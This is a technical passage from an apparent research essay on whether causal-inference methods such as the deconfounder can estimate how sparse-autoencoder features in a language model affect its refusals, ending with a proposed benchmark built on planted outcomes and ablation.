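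This is true if Z has to be a function of the two features, as pinpointing requires. Otherwise, a model with a common cause fits the same pair perfectly:

A1 = 0.8Z + noise

A2 = 1.25Z + noise

Here Z has variance 1, and the noise terms have variances of 0.36 and 0.4375. The variances of A1 and A2 and their covariance are the same as in the causal version, so a researcher can't tell the versions apart by checking these two features alone, and could mistake a step in the model's computation for a property of the prompt. Adding a third feature, A3 = A2 + noise, helps because a single normally distributed Z can then fit the data only if it equals A2. With more components, a factor model might again fit the data in a way that hides the causal link.

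Wang and Blei's other example shows that a causal link doesn't always rule out a valid Z. They set A2 = |A1| + noise. Z = |A1| then works, because A1 can still be positive or negative once its size |A1| is fixed, and its sign carries no information about A2. The example doesn't apply to SAE features, because they are never negative and |A1| is just A1. It could apply to a probe score if later layers depended on the score's size but not its sign, which seems unlikely for a concept such as harmfulness.

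Wang and Blei add that it is hard to tell from data that no valid Z exists without knowing the form of the causal link. Taking all the features from one layer avoids this difficulty, but then the study can't show how harm features act through refusal features in later layers.

### The tension with sparsity

A better SAE may not suit the deconfounder better. In the simplest case that Michaud and colleagues analyse, every concept is either present or absent and has its own feature. If the concepts occur independently, the features are independent too, and a factor model has no shared dependence to find. Harmfulness would then affect only one feature. If it also affected refusal through an unrecorded route, it would be a single-cause confounder, which the deconfounder can't remove.

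Concepts often occur together, so the weapon and harm features would be correlated even in an ideal SAE. But the harm feature would then be the shared cause itself. Z would have to equal that feature, so the feature would have no variation left once Z was known. The researcher wouldn't need a substitute confounder anyway, because a plain regression on all the features would already include harmfulness.

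The two methods need different data. To recover the true concepts, Chen and colleagues assume, among other things, that the concepts rarely occur together. Strong infinite confounding requires each shared concept to affect a growing number of features.

Real SAEs fall short of the ideal, so a factor model can find dependence among their features. But much of this dependence may come from split concepts and families of features, which break the independence condition. The most favourable case is a shared concept that has no feature of its own but drives several otherwise unrelated ones. The intent behind a request might fit this case if it produces weapon vocabulary, hostility and urgency, and if these vary independently among people with the same intent.

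### Testing for leftover dependence

The predictive check averages over many hidden feature values, so it can miss a few strongly dependent pairs. Residual correlations can locate these pairs. The researcher fits the factor model on one set of prompts and runs the test on another. For each pair of features, the researcher estimates Z from all the other features, uses it to predict the pair, and subtracts the predictions from the real values. If the condition holds and Z is accurate, the two residuals should be almost uncorrelated. When Z sorts prompts into classes, the researcher can instead calculate φ within each class.

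Two features' remainders can be correlated even when the condition holds, because both predictions share the error in Z. Suppose there are 50 features, each equal to U plus its own noise, and that U and each noise term have variance 1. The condition holds exactly, but the remainders of any pair have a correlation of 0.02, since the other 48 features don't determine U perfectly. With a million prompts, the random error in a correlation is only about 0.001, so a test against zero would wrongly reject the condition. A better test is to run the same procedure on data simulated from the fitted model and compare the results.

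Testing many pairs also requires a much stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent level. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and a test at that level would flag about 25,000 of them even if all were independent. For rare features, counts of how often two features fire together are easier to interpret than φ. Two independent features that each fire on 0.3 percent of a million tokens should fire together about nine times, so if they never do, that is clear evidence of dependence.

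Tests on pairs can also miss exclusive-or patterns, in which a feature fires when exactly one of two others does. The researcher can check the test's sensitivity by adding a hidden concept of known strength to simulated data and seeing whether the test detects it. This would answer D'Amour's objection that passing a weak test provides little evidence.

A large residual correlation can come from a split concept or from a missing concept that also affects refusal. A split concept may do little harm, because a regression can separate the effects of correlated features as long as nothing else confounds them. But a missing concept that affects refusal biases the estimates. Since we can't tell these causes apart from the correlation alone, the contradiction argument for the deconfounder fails when splitting alone could account for the dependence.

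Adding components to Z until the correlations disappear can make matters worse, because some components may just copy the features. Wang and Blei suggest merging highly correlated treatments, such as two painkillers that doctors always prescribe together. A researcher could likewise merge the features of a split concept or a family and estimate one effect for the group. This would probably bring the data closer to meeting the condition, but the researcher could no longer tell which feature in the group affects refusal.

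## Is anything left unmeasured, and do features vary enough?

A shared concept that the factor model misses biases the estimates only if it affects refusal through a route the researcher has not recorded. A language model is a known sequence of calculations, so we can list every route from a prompt to the output, which nobody can do for the routes from ancestry to disease. All the routes in a language model pass through the activations at any one layer, which a researcher can record in full. Doing so removes hidden confounding but leaves almost no variation for estimating the effect of a single feature.

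### One layer carries everything

When a standard model processes a 30-token prompt, each layer passes 30 activations to the next, which receives no other information about the prompt. The next layer's attention step rescales each activation and multiplies it by fixed weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to determine how much of each value to add. A second step then updates each position separately, again with fixed weights. The 30 new activations therefore depend only on the 30 old ones. After the last layer, the final step computes the next-token probabilities from the activation at the last position.

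In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this argument to prove that the activations at any one layer, taken at all positions, determine the next-token probabilities. They also tested this on a 30-layer model. They ran "What language is spoken in France?" and, at each layer in turn, replaced all the activations with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australian question. The test was almost certain to succeed, because the later layers were repeating the same arithmetic on the same numbers, but it does confirm that the model's code has no other path from the prompt to the output.

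Let H be all the activations at one layer. The log-odds of refusal are then Y = F(H), where F is the same function for every prompt. The potential outcome Y(h) = F(h) is therefore also the same for every prompt, so it cannot correlate with anything and there is no confounding. Harmfulness still affects refusal, but only by changing H, so g in the linear model is zero.

The argument covers only the next token. In a longer reply, each new token starts at the bottom of the network, where attention reads the prompt's activations in the lower layers and so bypasses the recorded layer. A researcher can avoid this problem by using the log-odds of the reply's first word as the outcome, or by also recording the layer at the reply's positions.

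### What the analyst drops

The running example records m features at one layer, only at the last token. It omits the activations at other positions, the features outside the chosen set, and the SAE's reconstruction error e. Any nonzero g must come from these omissions.

Studies often omit positions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reads SAE features only at the position where the model is about to respond, and acknowledges that this excludes earlier features driven by the input. Such omissions can create a single-cause confounder, as in the earlier example of a prompt that names a prescription drug. If a later layer reads the name from the name's position and adds 1.5 to the log-odds of refusal, the one recorded feature that responds to the name gets a b of 1.5, even if that feature has no effect.

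Recording a later layer reduces this problem because fewer attention steps remain that could read the other positions. After the last layer, only the last position matters. But features recorded that late may represent little more than the word the model is about to produce, so they would explain less about why it refuses.

Leaving out features has the same effect. Suppose a feature for nerve agents adds 4 to the log-odds, but the researcher drops it because it fires on only one prompt in 1,000. It always fires together with a recorded chemistry feature, which fires on one prompt in 200 and has no effect. A fifth of the prompts with the chemistry feature on also mention nerve agents, so the chemistry feature appears to add 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If no other recorded feature responds to nerve agents, their mention is again a single-cause confounder, even though two of the model's features respond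 to it.

Keeping the whole dictionary still leaves out the SAE's error, e, which depends systematically on the text. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) reports that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length, and that larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same contexts as smaller ones. The error could easily carry part of a concept such as harmfulness, so omitting it could bias the estimates, whereas omitting random noise would only make them less precise.

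Two other studies suggest that some behaviours depend on what the features miss. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined whether models resist a stated social norm that doesn't fit the country in question. In Qwen, a few SAE features captured most of the decision. In two other models, the decision was spread over many directions and the SAEs lost part of it. The SAEs' reconstruction error in those models was larger than the variation between prompts at almost every layer. In the study of refusals and wrong answers described earlier, Kazei searched all 32,768 features for one that marked wrong answers in general and found only features for topic, phrasing and format. The cause of the wrong answers may be spread over many features, or lie in e or at other positions.

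Choosing an SAE with a smaller reconstruction error may not help much. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours. The share of variance an SAE failed to reconstruct was almost unrelated to mistakes about the sign of features' combined effects, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

A researcher can at least record e, since it is the activation minus its reconstruction. If the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, there is an even simpler solution. The researcher regresses Y on the activation's 2,048 entries to get a list of weights w. Adding one unit of feature j adds its direction dj to the activation, so

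bj = w · dj

This gives an effect for all 32,768 features from 2,048 coefficients, without omitting e or any feature. It still leaves out the other positions and needs the activation to vary in every direction. Because later layers are nonlinear, w describes at best an average response.

### Measuring everything leaves nothing to compare

The natural next step is to record all the positions and adjust for them. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts give different activations at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof covers standard architectures and training by gradient descent. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and their algorithm recovered the exact prompt from the activations at one layer.

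In a chat model, every prompt ends with the same formatting tokens, so the activations at earlier positions, H, already identify the user's text. Holding H fixed therefore fixes the prompt and every feature at the last token. This leaves no confounding, but it also leaves no overlap, because no two prompts share the same H and differ in whether A1 is on.

Any estimate must therefore come from comparing prompts that are similar but not identical, using a model to account for the remaining differences. A linear regression does this by assuming that each feature has the same effect in every prompt. The less often features vary separately, the more the estimate depends on this assumption.

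### General and specific features

The table adds invented log-odds to the earlier example of an explosives feature that fires only when the weapon feature does.

| Weapon feature | Explosives feature | Share of harmful prompts | Average log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 60% | −1 |
| on | off | 30% | 1 |
| on | on | 10% | 4 |
| off | on | none | unknown |

An additive regression gives coefficients of 2 for the weapon feature and 3 for the explosives feature, and predicts 2 for the missing row. But if later layers respond to explosives whether or not the weapon feature is on, the true value could be 4. If they respond to explosives only when the weapon feature is on, it could be −1. So switching off the weapon feature on an explosives prompt might lower the log-odds by 2, 0 or 5, and all three fit the records equally well. An ablation would show which is correct, but it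 would create a combination that no prompt produces.

Such pairs are common. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features in an SAE with about 131,000 features, by correlating when features fire. That is only about one in 75,000 of all possible pairs, but nearly one pair per feature. Some pairs found this way may have no connection in meaning. *Tree SAE* describes a "child" feature that fired only where its supposed parent was weakly active, on unrelated text. Even for unrelated features, overlap fails if the records never contain one without the other, because the needed comparison is missing.

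*SynthSAEBench* also generates sibling features that never fire together, as features for two dog breeds might not, so the row with both features on is empty. Splitting and absorption in real SAEs can leave similar gaps.

The additive model may predict the missing rows poorly. Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of steering two features nearly added up, but they used probes to measure simple concepts. *Behavioral Compositionality* tested steering on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Adding up the effects of single features left a residual of 0.64 on the study's scale, and including pairwise interactions reduced it to 0.39. Estimating an interaction from records requires prompts with every combination of the two features, but these families of features lack some combinations.

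### The cost of near-duplicates

Two features that almost always move together leave a little variation to work with, but it is expensive to use. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect is

1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 the factor is about 5, at 0.99 it is 50, and at 0.999 it is 500. A million prompts with r = 0.99 are worth about 20,000 with uncorrelated features. With more than two features, r² becomes the share of one feature's variance that all the others together explain, so recording more of the layer pushes it towards 1.

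Prompts are easy to produce, so using 50 times as many may be practical. The larger problem is bias, which more prompts do not reduce. Suppose A1 and A2 each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference, A1 − A2, has a variance of only 0.02, and the regression relies on this difference to separate the two effects. Suppose also that an omitted influence on refusal, with variance 1 and an effect of 1, has a correlation of 0.07 with the difference and none with the sum. The estimate for one feature is then about 0.5 too high and the other about 0.5 too low. If the features were uncorrelated, the same omitted influence would shift each estimate by only about 0.05.

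When two features are near-duplicates, their combined effect is still easy to estimate, so a researcher can often learn that the pair matters without learning which feature does.

### Wang and Jordan on features as causes

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) develops a related method for a setting much like that of a complete layer. (Yixin Wang is also a co-author of the deconfounder.) Someone who sees only an object X, such as an image or a review, gives it a label Y. The object fully determines the label, so there is no hidden confounding between them. The object's parts, X1 to Xm, such as pixels or word counts, correlate because they share a hidden common cause C, such as the image's design. A feature is a function f(X), and the problem is to find features that determine the label and ignore those that only correlate with it.

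Changing a feature means changing the object, and there are usually many ways to do so. Wang and Jordan use a *functional intervention*, which holds C fixed and draws a new object from those that share C and have the desired feature value. Under their conditions, the average result is

E[Y | do(f(X) = z)] = E[ E(Y | C, f(X) = z) ]

where the outer average runs over C. This is the adjustment formula from the start, with C in place of U.

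Unlike an ablation, a functional intervention also changes whatever accompanies the feature at a fixed C. In the table above, harmful prompts average 4 with the explosives feature on and −0.33 with it off, a difference of 4.33, but the additive b was only 3. The extra 1.33 comes from the weapon feature, which is always on when the explosives feature is. Even if the explosives feature had no effect, its functional effect would be 1.33, so the method would attribute an effect to a feature that has none. The two kinds of effect agree when the features are independent given C, but real SAE features probably aren't.

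Wang and Jordan list three conditions for calculating the effect from records:

- Pinpointability: the whole object determines C. They need this to define the intervention, since there is no hidden confounder to remove.
- Positivity: the parts that the feature uses can take all their values at each value of C.
- Observability: those parts can also take every combination of values in the data as a whole.

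Positivity fails if the feature uses every part of the object, because the parts then determine C. D'Amour identified the same conflict in the deconfounder. Observability fails when one part is an exact function of the others, Xj = k(the rest). The difference Xj − k(the rest) is then always zero in the data, so adding any multiple of it to a prediction doesn't change the fit. Wang and Jordan therefore consider only features that depend on a small subset of the parts.

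### CAUSAL-REP and its results on text

Their algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, searches for good features. It first fits a factor model to the objects and uses the estimated hidden variable as C. It then looks for features that are likely to be both necessary and sufficient for the label, meaning that the label would appear with the feature and disappear without it. Records cannot fix that probability, but they give a lower bound:

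P(Y = y | do(feature present)) − P(Y = y | do(feature absent))

CAUSAL-REP maximises this bound for each feature while holding the other features fixed. One penalty grows without limit as C approaches explaining all of a feature's variance, and another discourages features that use many parts. If a causal feature and a non-causal feature are perfectly correlated, the algorithm excludes both, which is safer than guessing but doesn't identify the cause.

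Wang and Jordan tested CAUSAL-REP on word counts from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp reviews, with star ratings as labels. They inserted "as", "also", "am" and "an" into positive reviews until their correlation with the rating was about 0.9. Logistic regression ranked these words as the most informative and predicted poorly on reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP selected more relevant words, and its accuracy hardly changed.

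A second experiment used no artificial words. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test reviews and on "counterfactual" ones, which follow a different distribution from the training data.

| Data set | Logistic regression, ordinary | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary | Logistic regression, counterfactual | CAUSAL-REP, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9 | 64.5 | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| IMDB-S | 83.6 | 68.2 | 57.0 | 62.1 |
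| Kindle | 85.0 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 57.2 |

CAUSAL-REP gained 5 to 10 points on the counterfactual reviews but lost up to 23 points on the ordinary ones. These results suggest that it relied less on non-causal words, but it probably discarded many useful words too. Neither experiment measured the effect of any individual word, so both give only indirect evidence about whether the method can separate causal words from non-causal ones. Star ratings also fit the theory badly, because the reviewer chooses them after using the product and the text does not fully determine them.

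The theory's first assumption suits a language model better, because the activations at a complete layer determine the next-token probabilities. The requirement that each feature depend on only a few parts is harder to satisfy at the same time. If the parts are the entries of an activation, an SAE feature generally depends on all 2,048 of them. If the parts are the features themselves, each feature depends only on itself, but the parts then omit e and the other positions, so they no longer determine the output.

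### A score for missing combinations

Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score is easier to reuse. They prove that if features do not cause one another, and every value of each feature is possible at every value of C, then every combination of feature values must be possible. On a scatter plot, two such features fill a rectangle, even if they are correlated. After each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is the largest distance from a point in the full rectangle to the nearest possible combination.

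In the invented data with 1,000 prompts, all four combinations of A1 and A2 occur, so the score is 0. For the weapon and explosives features, the combination (0, 1) never occurs and its nearest neighbours are at distance 1, so the score is 1. The score would flag this pair without any labels or outcome data. It cannot show whether a causal link or the shared concept explains the missing combination, but either would be a problem for the deconfounder.

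Wang and Jordan tested the score on image data, where it correctly ranked between 89 and 99.8 percent of pairs of entangled and disentangled representations. For SAEs, it would probably work best on two features at a time, because the number of random points they used to search for gaps grows tenfold with each added feature, and an SAE that allows only 50 features to be active at once can never fill the full rectangle. The score also treats a combination that occurs once in a million prompts as possible, so it would be useful to count how often each combination occurs as well.

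### When the adjustment variables encode the treatment

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show how quickly overlap can disappear when researchers adjust for a rich representation of text. They study how a property of a document, such as positive wording in a review, affects readers. Other properties, such as the type of product, confound the comparison, so researchers often adjust for a representation learned from the full text. But that representation also contains the positive words, so it reveals which documents received the treatment.

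They measure the problem with the propensity score, the probability that a document has the treatment given its representation. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the representation. For any margin α below one half, they prove that

share of documents with a score between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

For example, if a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of documents, at most 10 percent of documents can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest have few counterparts with the opposite treatment.

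In simulations with a topic model, which summarises each document as a mixture of topics, an average of 99.98 percent of documents had scores outside that range. Removing the words that defined the treatment before fitting the topic model cut the share to 1.7 percent. It also reduced the bias of a weighted estimate from 0.09 to 0.009, when the true effect was 0.5. Erasing everything in the representation that linearly predicted the treatment also restored overlap, but left a bias of 0.11, the same as with no adjustment. Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so this erased them too.

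To check an SAE feature with this bound, such as the weapon feature, a researcher can train a classifier to predict whether the feature is on from the adjustment variables, such as the substitute confounder or the other features. If the classifier's error on new prompts is very low, few of those prompts offer a useful comparison. However, if a feature fires on only 0.3 percent of prompts, a classifier that always predicts "off" also has an error of just 0.3 percent. For rare features, the researcher should therefore compare the trained classifier's error with the error from always predicting "off", and choose a smaller α.

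The remedy carries over less well. A researcher could delete weapon words from each prompt, run the model again, and adjust for the new activations. But those words may be what makes the request harmful, and later layers may use information from their positions. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that words defining a treatment can also carry information needed for adjustment. Deleting the weapon words would restore overlap by leaving the confounder out of the adjustment. To separate the feature's effect from the effect of the words, the researcher would need prompts in which the words appear but the feature stays off, and such prompts are very rare when the feature detects weapons well.

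## The closest experiments and a direct test

No published study appears to have applied the deconfounder to features inside a language model, but some recent ones come close. One applies it to advertisements written by a language model, and others use SAE features or a model's internal representation to estimate causal effects.

### Marketing labels as treatments

*Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (You, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) studies 29,177 cosmetics advertisements on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Marketers chose labels for each ad from a list of 72, such as "oil control" or "dating-ready", and a language model wrote the text from them. The labels are the treatments, and the outcomes are likes, comments and saves. The campaign's budget is a likely hidden confounder, since it can affect both the choice of labels and the audience's response.

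Their method, D-VAE, fits a factor model with 12 hidden components to the labels. A neural network then predicts engagement from the text and the resulting substitute confounder. The factor model scored 0.72 on Wang and Blei's predictive check. You and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model captured the shared confounding, because 0.72 is far above the threshold of 0.1. But a well-fitting model should score about 0.5, and no score could confirm that the model captured the shared confounding, because the check doesn't use the engagement data.

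The substitute also adds less than it seems to. You and colleagues log-transform the labels before fitting the factor model. Each label is either 0 or 1, so the transformation only swaps these for two other numbers, and the substitute is still a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant. Adding such a sum to a linear regression that already has an intercept and all 72 labels can't improve the fit. They report a gain in R² of about 0.13, which must come from something else, perhaps a nonlinear outcome model.

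They also bound the error that single-label confounders could cause. The combined error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all 72 effects) is at most 0.243. The average effect is about 0.081, so this bound can't show that a typical label has any effect.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the method is useful. For 30 advertisements, D-VAE and a panel of five marketing experts each chose new labels, and a language model rewrote the text. Among 120 users of the platform, the D-VAE versions got 32.7 percent more engagement than the originals and did about as well as the experts' versions. Labels chosen by a similar network without the deconfounder didn't significantly improve engagement, but You and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two networks. The experiment also tested whole sets of labels, so it doesn't show which labels mattered.

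In a simulation with known effects, the treatments were five attributes of 4,000 politicians' biographies, such as military experience. D-VAE had smaller errors than ordinary regression, two machine-learning estimators and a method by Imai and Nakamura, even when a confounder affected only the military attribute. But its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effects only 32 to 72 percent of the time. D-VAE also used a language model's representation of each biography, and the hidden confounders came from cues in the same text, so its smaller errors may have little to do with the factor model. All five attributes had effects, so the simulation couldn't test whether the method recognises an attribute that has none.

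### SAE features as adjustment variables

In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field used SAE features to represent the confounder. They took real texts with topic labels and made an artificial treatment and an artificial outcome both depend on the topic, with a true treatment effect of 2. They gave the estimators the texts but not the topics.

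They trained an SAE with 128 features on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a text. To choose which features to adjust for, they started with none and added features that predicted the treatment. They stopped when a test on separate data no longer showed that the remaining features improved the prediction. The treatment should then be independent of the remaining features given the chosen ones, which is a different condition from the deconfounder's.

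The table gives the average bias for 18,331 newsgroup posts with three topic groups and 62,007 European Union laws with five overlapping topics. Matching compares treated and untreated texts with similar feature values and discards the rest. Double machine learning predicts the treatment and the outcome from the adjustment variables, then uses both predictions to estimate the effect.

| Adjustment | Bias, posts | Treated texts kept | Bias, laws | Treated texts kept |
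|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | all | 0.286 | all |
| Embeddings, double machine learning | 0.191 | all | 0.291 | all |
| SAE features, double machine learning | 0.054 | all | 0.132 | all |
| SAE features, matching | 0.021 | 0.30% | 0.034 | 0.25% |
| Chosen SAE features, matching | 0.027 | 4.77% | 0.031 | 0.42% |

SAE features clearly carried information about the hidden topics. But matching on them left almost no treated texts to compare, and double machine learning, which kept all the texts, had more bias. Across ten of the simulations with posts, the number of chosen features ranged from 22 to 109. Zhong and colleagues suspect that many features encode the same topic, so the procedure picks different ones each time. Such redundancy is harmless when the features only stand in for a confounder, but it's a problem for a researcher who wants to know which feature affects refusal.

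### Texts that differ in one feature

Feldman and colleagues come closer to treating a feature as a cause. They generated 607,500 texts by steering three chat models along 81 SAE features, one at a time. The treatment was whether a text showed the feature strongly or weakly, and they planted an outcome with an average treatment effect of 5.

Steering one feature can change other properties of a text, so Feldman and colleagues needed to adjust for those properties. Embeddings of the full text predicted the treatment almost perfectly, which eliminated the overlap between treated and untreated texts. They therefore subtracted the part of each embedding value that the treatment predicted. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other properties still differ between the two groups after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to those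 differences.

In Feldman and colleagues' simulations, this subtraction greatly reduced the bias, but they built the artificial outcomes from the same reduced embeddings, so nothing the subtraction removed could confound the results. This favours their method. In Neubrander and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, a similar step erased the confounders too. Feldman and colleagues also estimate effects on a reader's response to a finished text, not on the model's own behaviour.

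Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also treat a property of a text as the cause, for example whether a politician's biography mentions military service. They have a language model write or repeat the biography and record the model's internal representation. From that representation they learn a smaller set of numbers that predicts readers' ratings. They call this set a "deconfounder" and adjust for it. Unlike Wang and Blei's substitute confounder, it depends on the outcome and summarises confounding features that are already in the recorded text.

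Their key assumption, separability, is that someone could change the military background without changing the other properties that affect ratings, so neither can be a function of the other. In simulations where separability held, their method had little bias and accurate confidence intervals. When the treatment and the confounder were overlapping topics, every method they tried did badly.

They also analysed 5,291 real ratings on a 0-to-100 scale. Their method estimated that military service raised a rating by 4.9 points, while two methods based on another language model gave −4.3 and 45.7. Nobody knows the true effect, but 45.7 is hardly believable. Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score was 0.10 for the first method and 0.41 for the other two, which suggests that the other two had worse gaps in overlap.

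Pairs of general and specific SAE features, such as the weapon and explosives features, would fail the separability assumption.

### False findings from entangled features

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* reverses the roles by treating features as the outcomes of a randomised trial. Randomisation removes confounding, but Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello show that a researcher can still get many false findings. If the treatment changes one property, every feature that even slightly encodes that property changes too. With enough data, all those changes become statistically significant, even after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

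In their illustration, one feature records the affected property exactly and each of the others contains 1 percent of it. If the treatment raises the property by 1, the other features rise by 0.01. In a trial with a million units, split equally, that rise is about five standard errors. The Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features is about 4.8 standard errors, so more than half of the features would probably pass, and with even more data the rest would too.

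They solve this by selecting the feature with the largest significant effect, adjusting for it, and retesting the others until none is significant. They tried it on photographs of faces with two planted effects on attributes such as hats and glasses. As the samples grew, standard tests flagged more irrelevant features, while the new procedure mostly returned the right two. In a real trial on ants, with 44 videos and 4,608 features, it returned one feature for grooming and one for a coloured mark in the background that happened to differ between the groups.

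This procedure wouldn't identify the causes of refusal, because in these trials the treatment affects the features. But significance tests have the same problem here as plain regression does with a million prompts.

### A proposed test with planted effects

No published study appears to have run the test proposed below. Like Zhong and colleagues' study, it would use real features, an artificial outcome and a hidden label, but the features would be the treatments.

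The researcher would run 100,000 prompts, half of them labelled harmful, through a chat model and record whether each feature is on or off at the last token. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT would be a good place to start because it has a public SAE with about 16,000 features. The number of active features in this SAE can vary between tokens, which avoids the fixed-total problem of TopK SAEs. In Feldman and colleagues' experiments, features at this layer also responded to steering more steadily than features at layers 9 and 31.

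From the features that fire on 5 to 95 percent of prompts, the researcher would choose 100 that correlate with the harm label and 200 others at random. Families such as the weapon and explosives features would stay in for one analysis and be merged for another, to show how much they affect the estimates. The planted outcome would be

Y = b1A1 + … + b300A300 + 2U + noise

where U is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for the rest, and the noise has variance 1. The methods would see Y and the features but not U.

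Twelve of the harm features would have effects, three each of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and the other b's would be zero. Small effects are necessary because nearly any method can find large ones, and negative effects expose methods that give features higher estimates just because they correlate with harmfulness. The researcher would pair each cause with a feature that has no effect but correlates about equally with the label. The main score would be the share of pairs in which a method gives the cause the larger estimate in absolute value. The researcher would also report the root-mean-square error, the coverage of the confidence intervals, and the error in predicting what happens when all 100 harm features move together.

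A control run would replace the real features with artificial ones that meet the independence condition exactly. Suppose each artificial harm feature fires on 30 percent of harmful prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones. The table gives the results calculated for an unlimited number of prompts. The second column covers a variant where 60 of the 100 harm features each have an effect of 0.1. The last column uses the 12 causes again and shows the predicted change in Y when every harm feature's firing rate rises from 10 to 30 percent and U stays fixed. The true change is 0 because the positive and negative effects cancel.

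| Method | Pairs correct, 12 causes | Pairs correct, 60 causes | Predicted joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature difference | 50% | 100% | none given |
| Plain regression | 75% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Deconfounder with two classes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Null-treatments method | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Regression with U known | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Plain regression adds about 0.09 to every harm feature's estimate. A feature with an effect of −0.1 then looks almost inactive, while its inactive partner seems to have an effect of 0.09. The null-treatments method, which assumes that most harm features are inactive, does well with 12 causes. With 60 causes, it treats their shared effect as bias and estimates an effect of −0.1 for the 40 inactive features.

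The deconfounder does well in the control because its factor model and additive outcome equation are both correct. Replacing the artificial features with real ones leaves the outcome equation unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from the features.

### Factors, independence and a second outcome

The researcher would fit the two-class model and factor models with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 components, then choose one before seeing Y, using only the predictive check and the fit on held-out prompts. The researcher should still report the results for all the models, because a method that works only with certain numbers of components is of little use to someone who doesn't know the true effects.

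With the labels, the researcher can examine the independence condition directly by calculating φ for each pair of features separately among harmful and harmless prompts. These results would be worth publishing even if the rest of the test failed. For each factor model, the researcher would also run the test for leftover correlations described earlier, including its sensitivity check.

A second planted outcome would test the objection that independence can't reveal effects. It would replace U with the output of a classifier that predicts harmfulness from the recorded features. In the control data, such a classifier can be right on about 99.5 percent of prompts, so the two outcomes would be almost identical. But the 2 points would now come from the features as a group. Raising all the harm features to their harmful firing rates would raise Y by nearly 2, whereas in the first version it would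 not change Y. The two-class deconfounder would predict a change of about 0 in both versions, which would be badly wrong in the second. Plain regression would predict about 1.7 in both, which would be badly wrong in the first.

This is also why a good predictive score must not count as success. The score depends only on the features, so a factor model gets the same score with either outcome, and would get it even if every b were zero. Grimmer and colleagues found that fits passing the predictive check can be as inaccurate as those failing it. A low score is a reason to reject a factor model, but a high score is not evidence that the estimated effects are right. Predicting the outcome well isn't enough either. In You and colleagues' tests, the D-VAE version with the lowest prediction error was one they rejected as causally unreliable.

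### The same methods against measured ablation

The second part of the proposal uses a real outcome, the log-odds that the model refuses. The researcher would apply the same methods to records of ordinary runs and finalize all the estimates before editing anything. The researcher would then ablate each of the 300 features on 1,000 prompts where it is on, for a total of 300,000 edited runs, leaving the SAE's error e in place. The benchmark is the average drop in the log-odds. Ablation can mislead when it creates unnatural activations or backup features take over, so the researcher should also ablate groups of features together.

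The estimates should be on the same scale as the benchmark. The simplest way is to fit the methods to the features' strengths and multiply each estimated b by the feature's average strength when it is on. The main score would be the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, calculated separately for the harm features. Comparing the results from two halves of the ablation prompts would show how much of any disagreement is noise in the benchmark.

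There is reason to expect some disagreement between deconfounder estimates and intervention effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that a stronger signal in observational data need not mean a larger intervention effect, whether the signal comes from correlations, rank tests or probe coefficients. A deconfounder estimate also comes from observational data, so only its added assumptions could make it more trustworthy than those measures. Munigety's results on GPT-2 suggest that single-feature scores are especially weak.

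Testing a second behaviour would guard against a result that holds only for refusal. Errors on multiple-choice questions would be a good choice because the possible answers are fixed and the outcome is easy to measure. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found SAE features that predict such errors across eight data sets, but many were entangled with the format, the topic or the structure of the answers. The methods would need to recognise these entangled features, which probably predict errors without causing them.

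The competing positions predict different results:

| Position | Planted outcome, real features | Measured ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The deconfounder works | Its errors are close to those of regression with U known | It agrees with ablation better than plain regression does |
| Independence does not reveal effects | Factor models that pass the check equally well give different effects | Good fits agree with ablation no better than poor ones |
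| Plain regression is enough | The two methods converge for single features as more harm features enter | The two methods agree with ablation about equally well |
| A further assumption is needed | The null-treatments method does best with 12 causes and fails with 60 | It does best only if ablation shows that most harm features are inactive |
| Researchers should intervene | No prediction, since there is no model behaviour to edit | Gradient estimates agree with ablation better than any method based on records |

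To test the third position, the researcher would repeat the planted analysis with 25, 50 and 100 harm features. In the control data, plain regression's error for a single feature falls from 0.25 with 25 features to 0.15 with 50 and 0.09 with 100, so any advantage of the deconfounder should shrink. With real features the error may fall more slowly, because near-duplicates add little new information about harmfulness.

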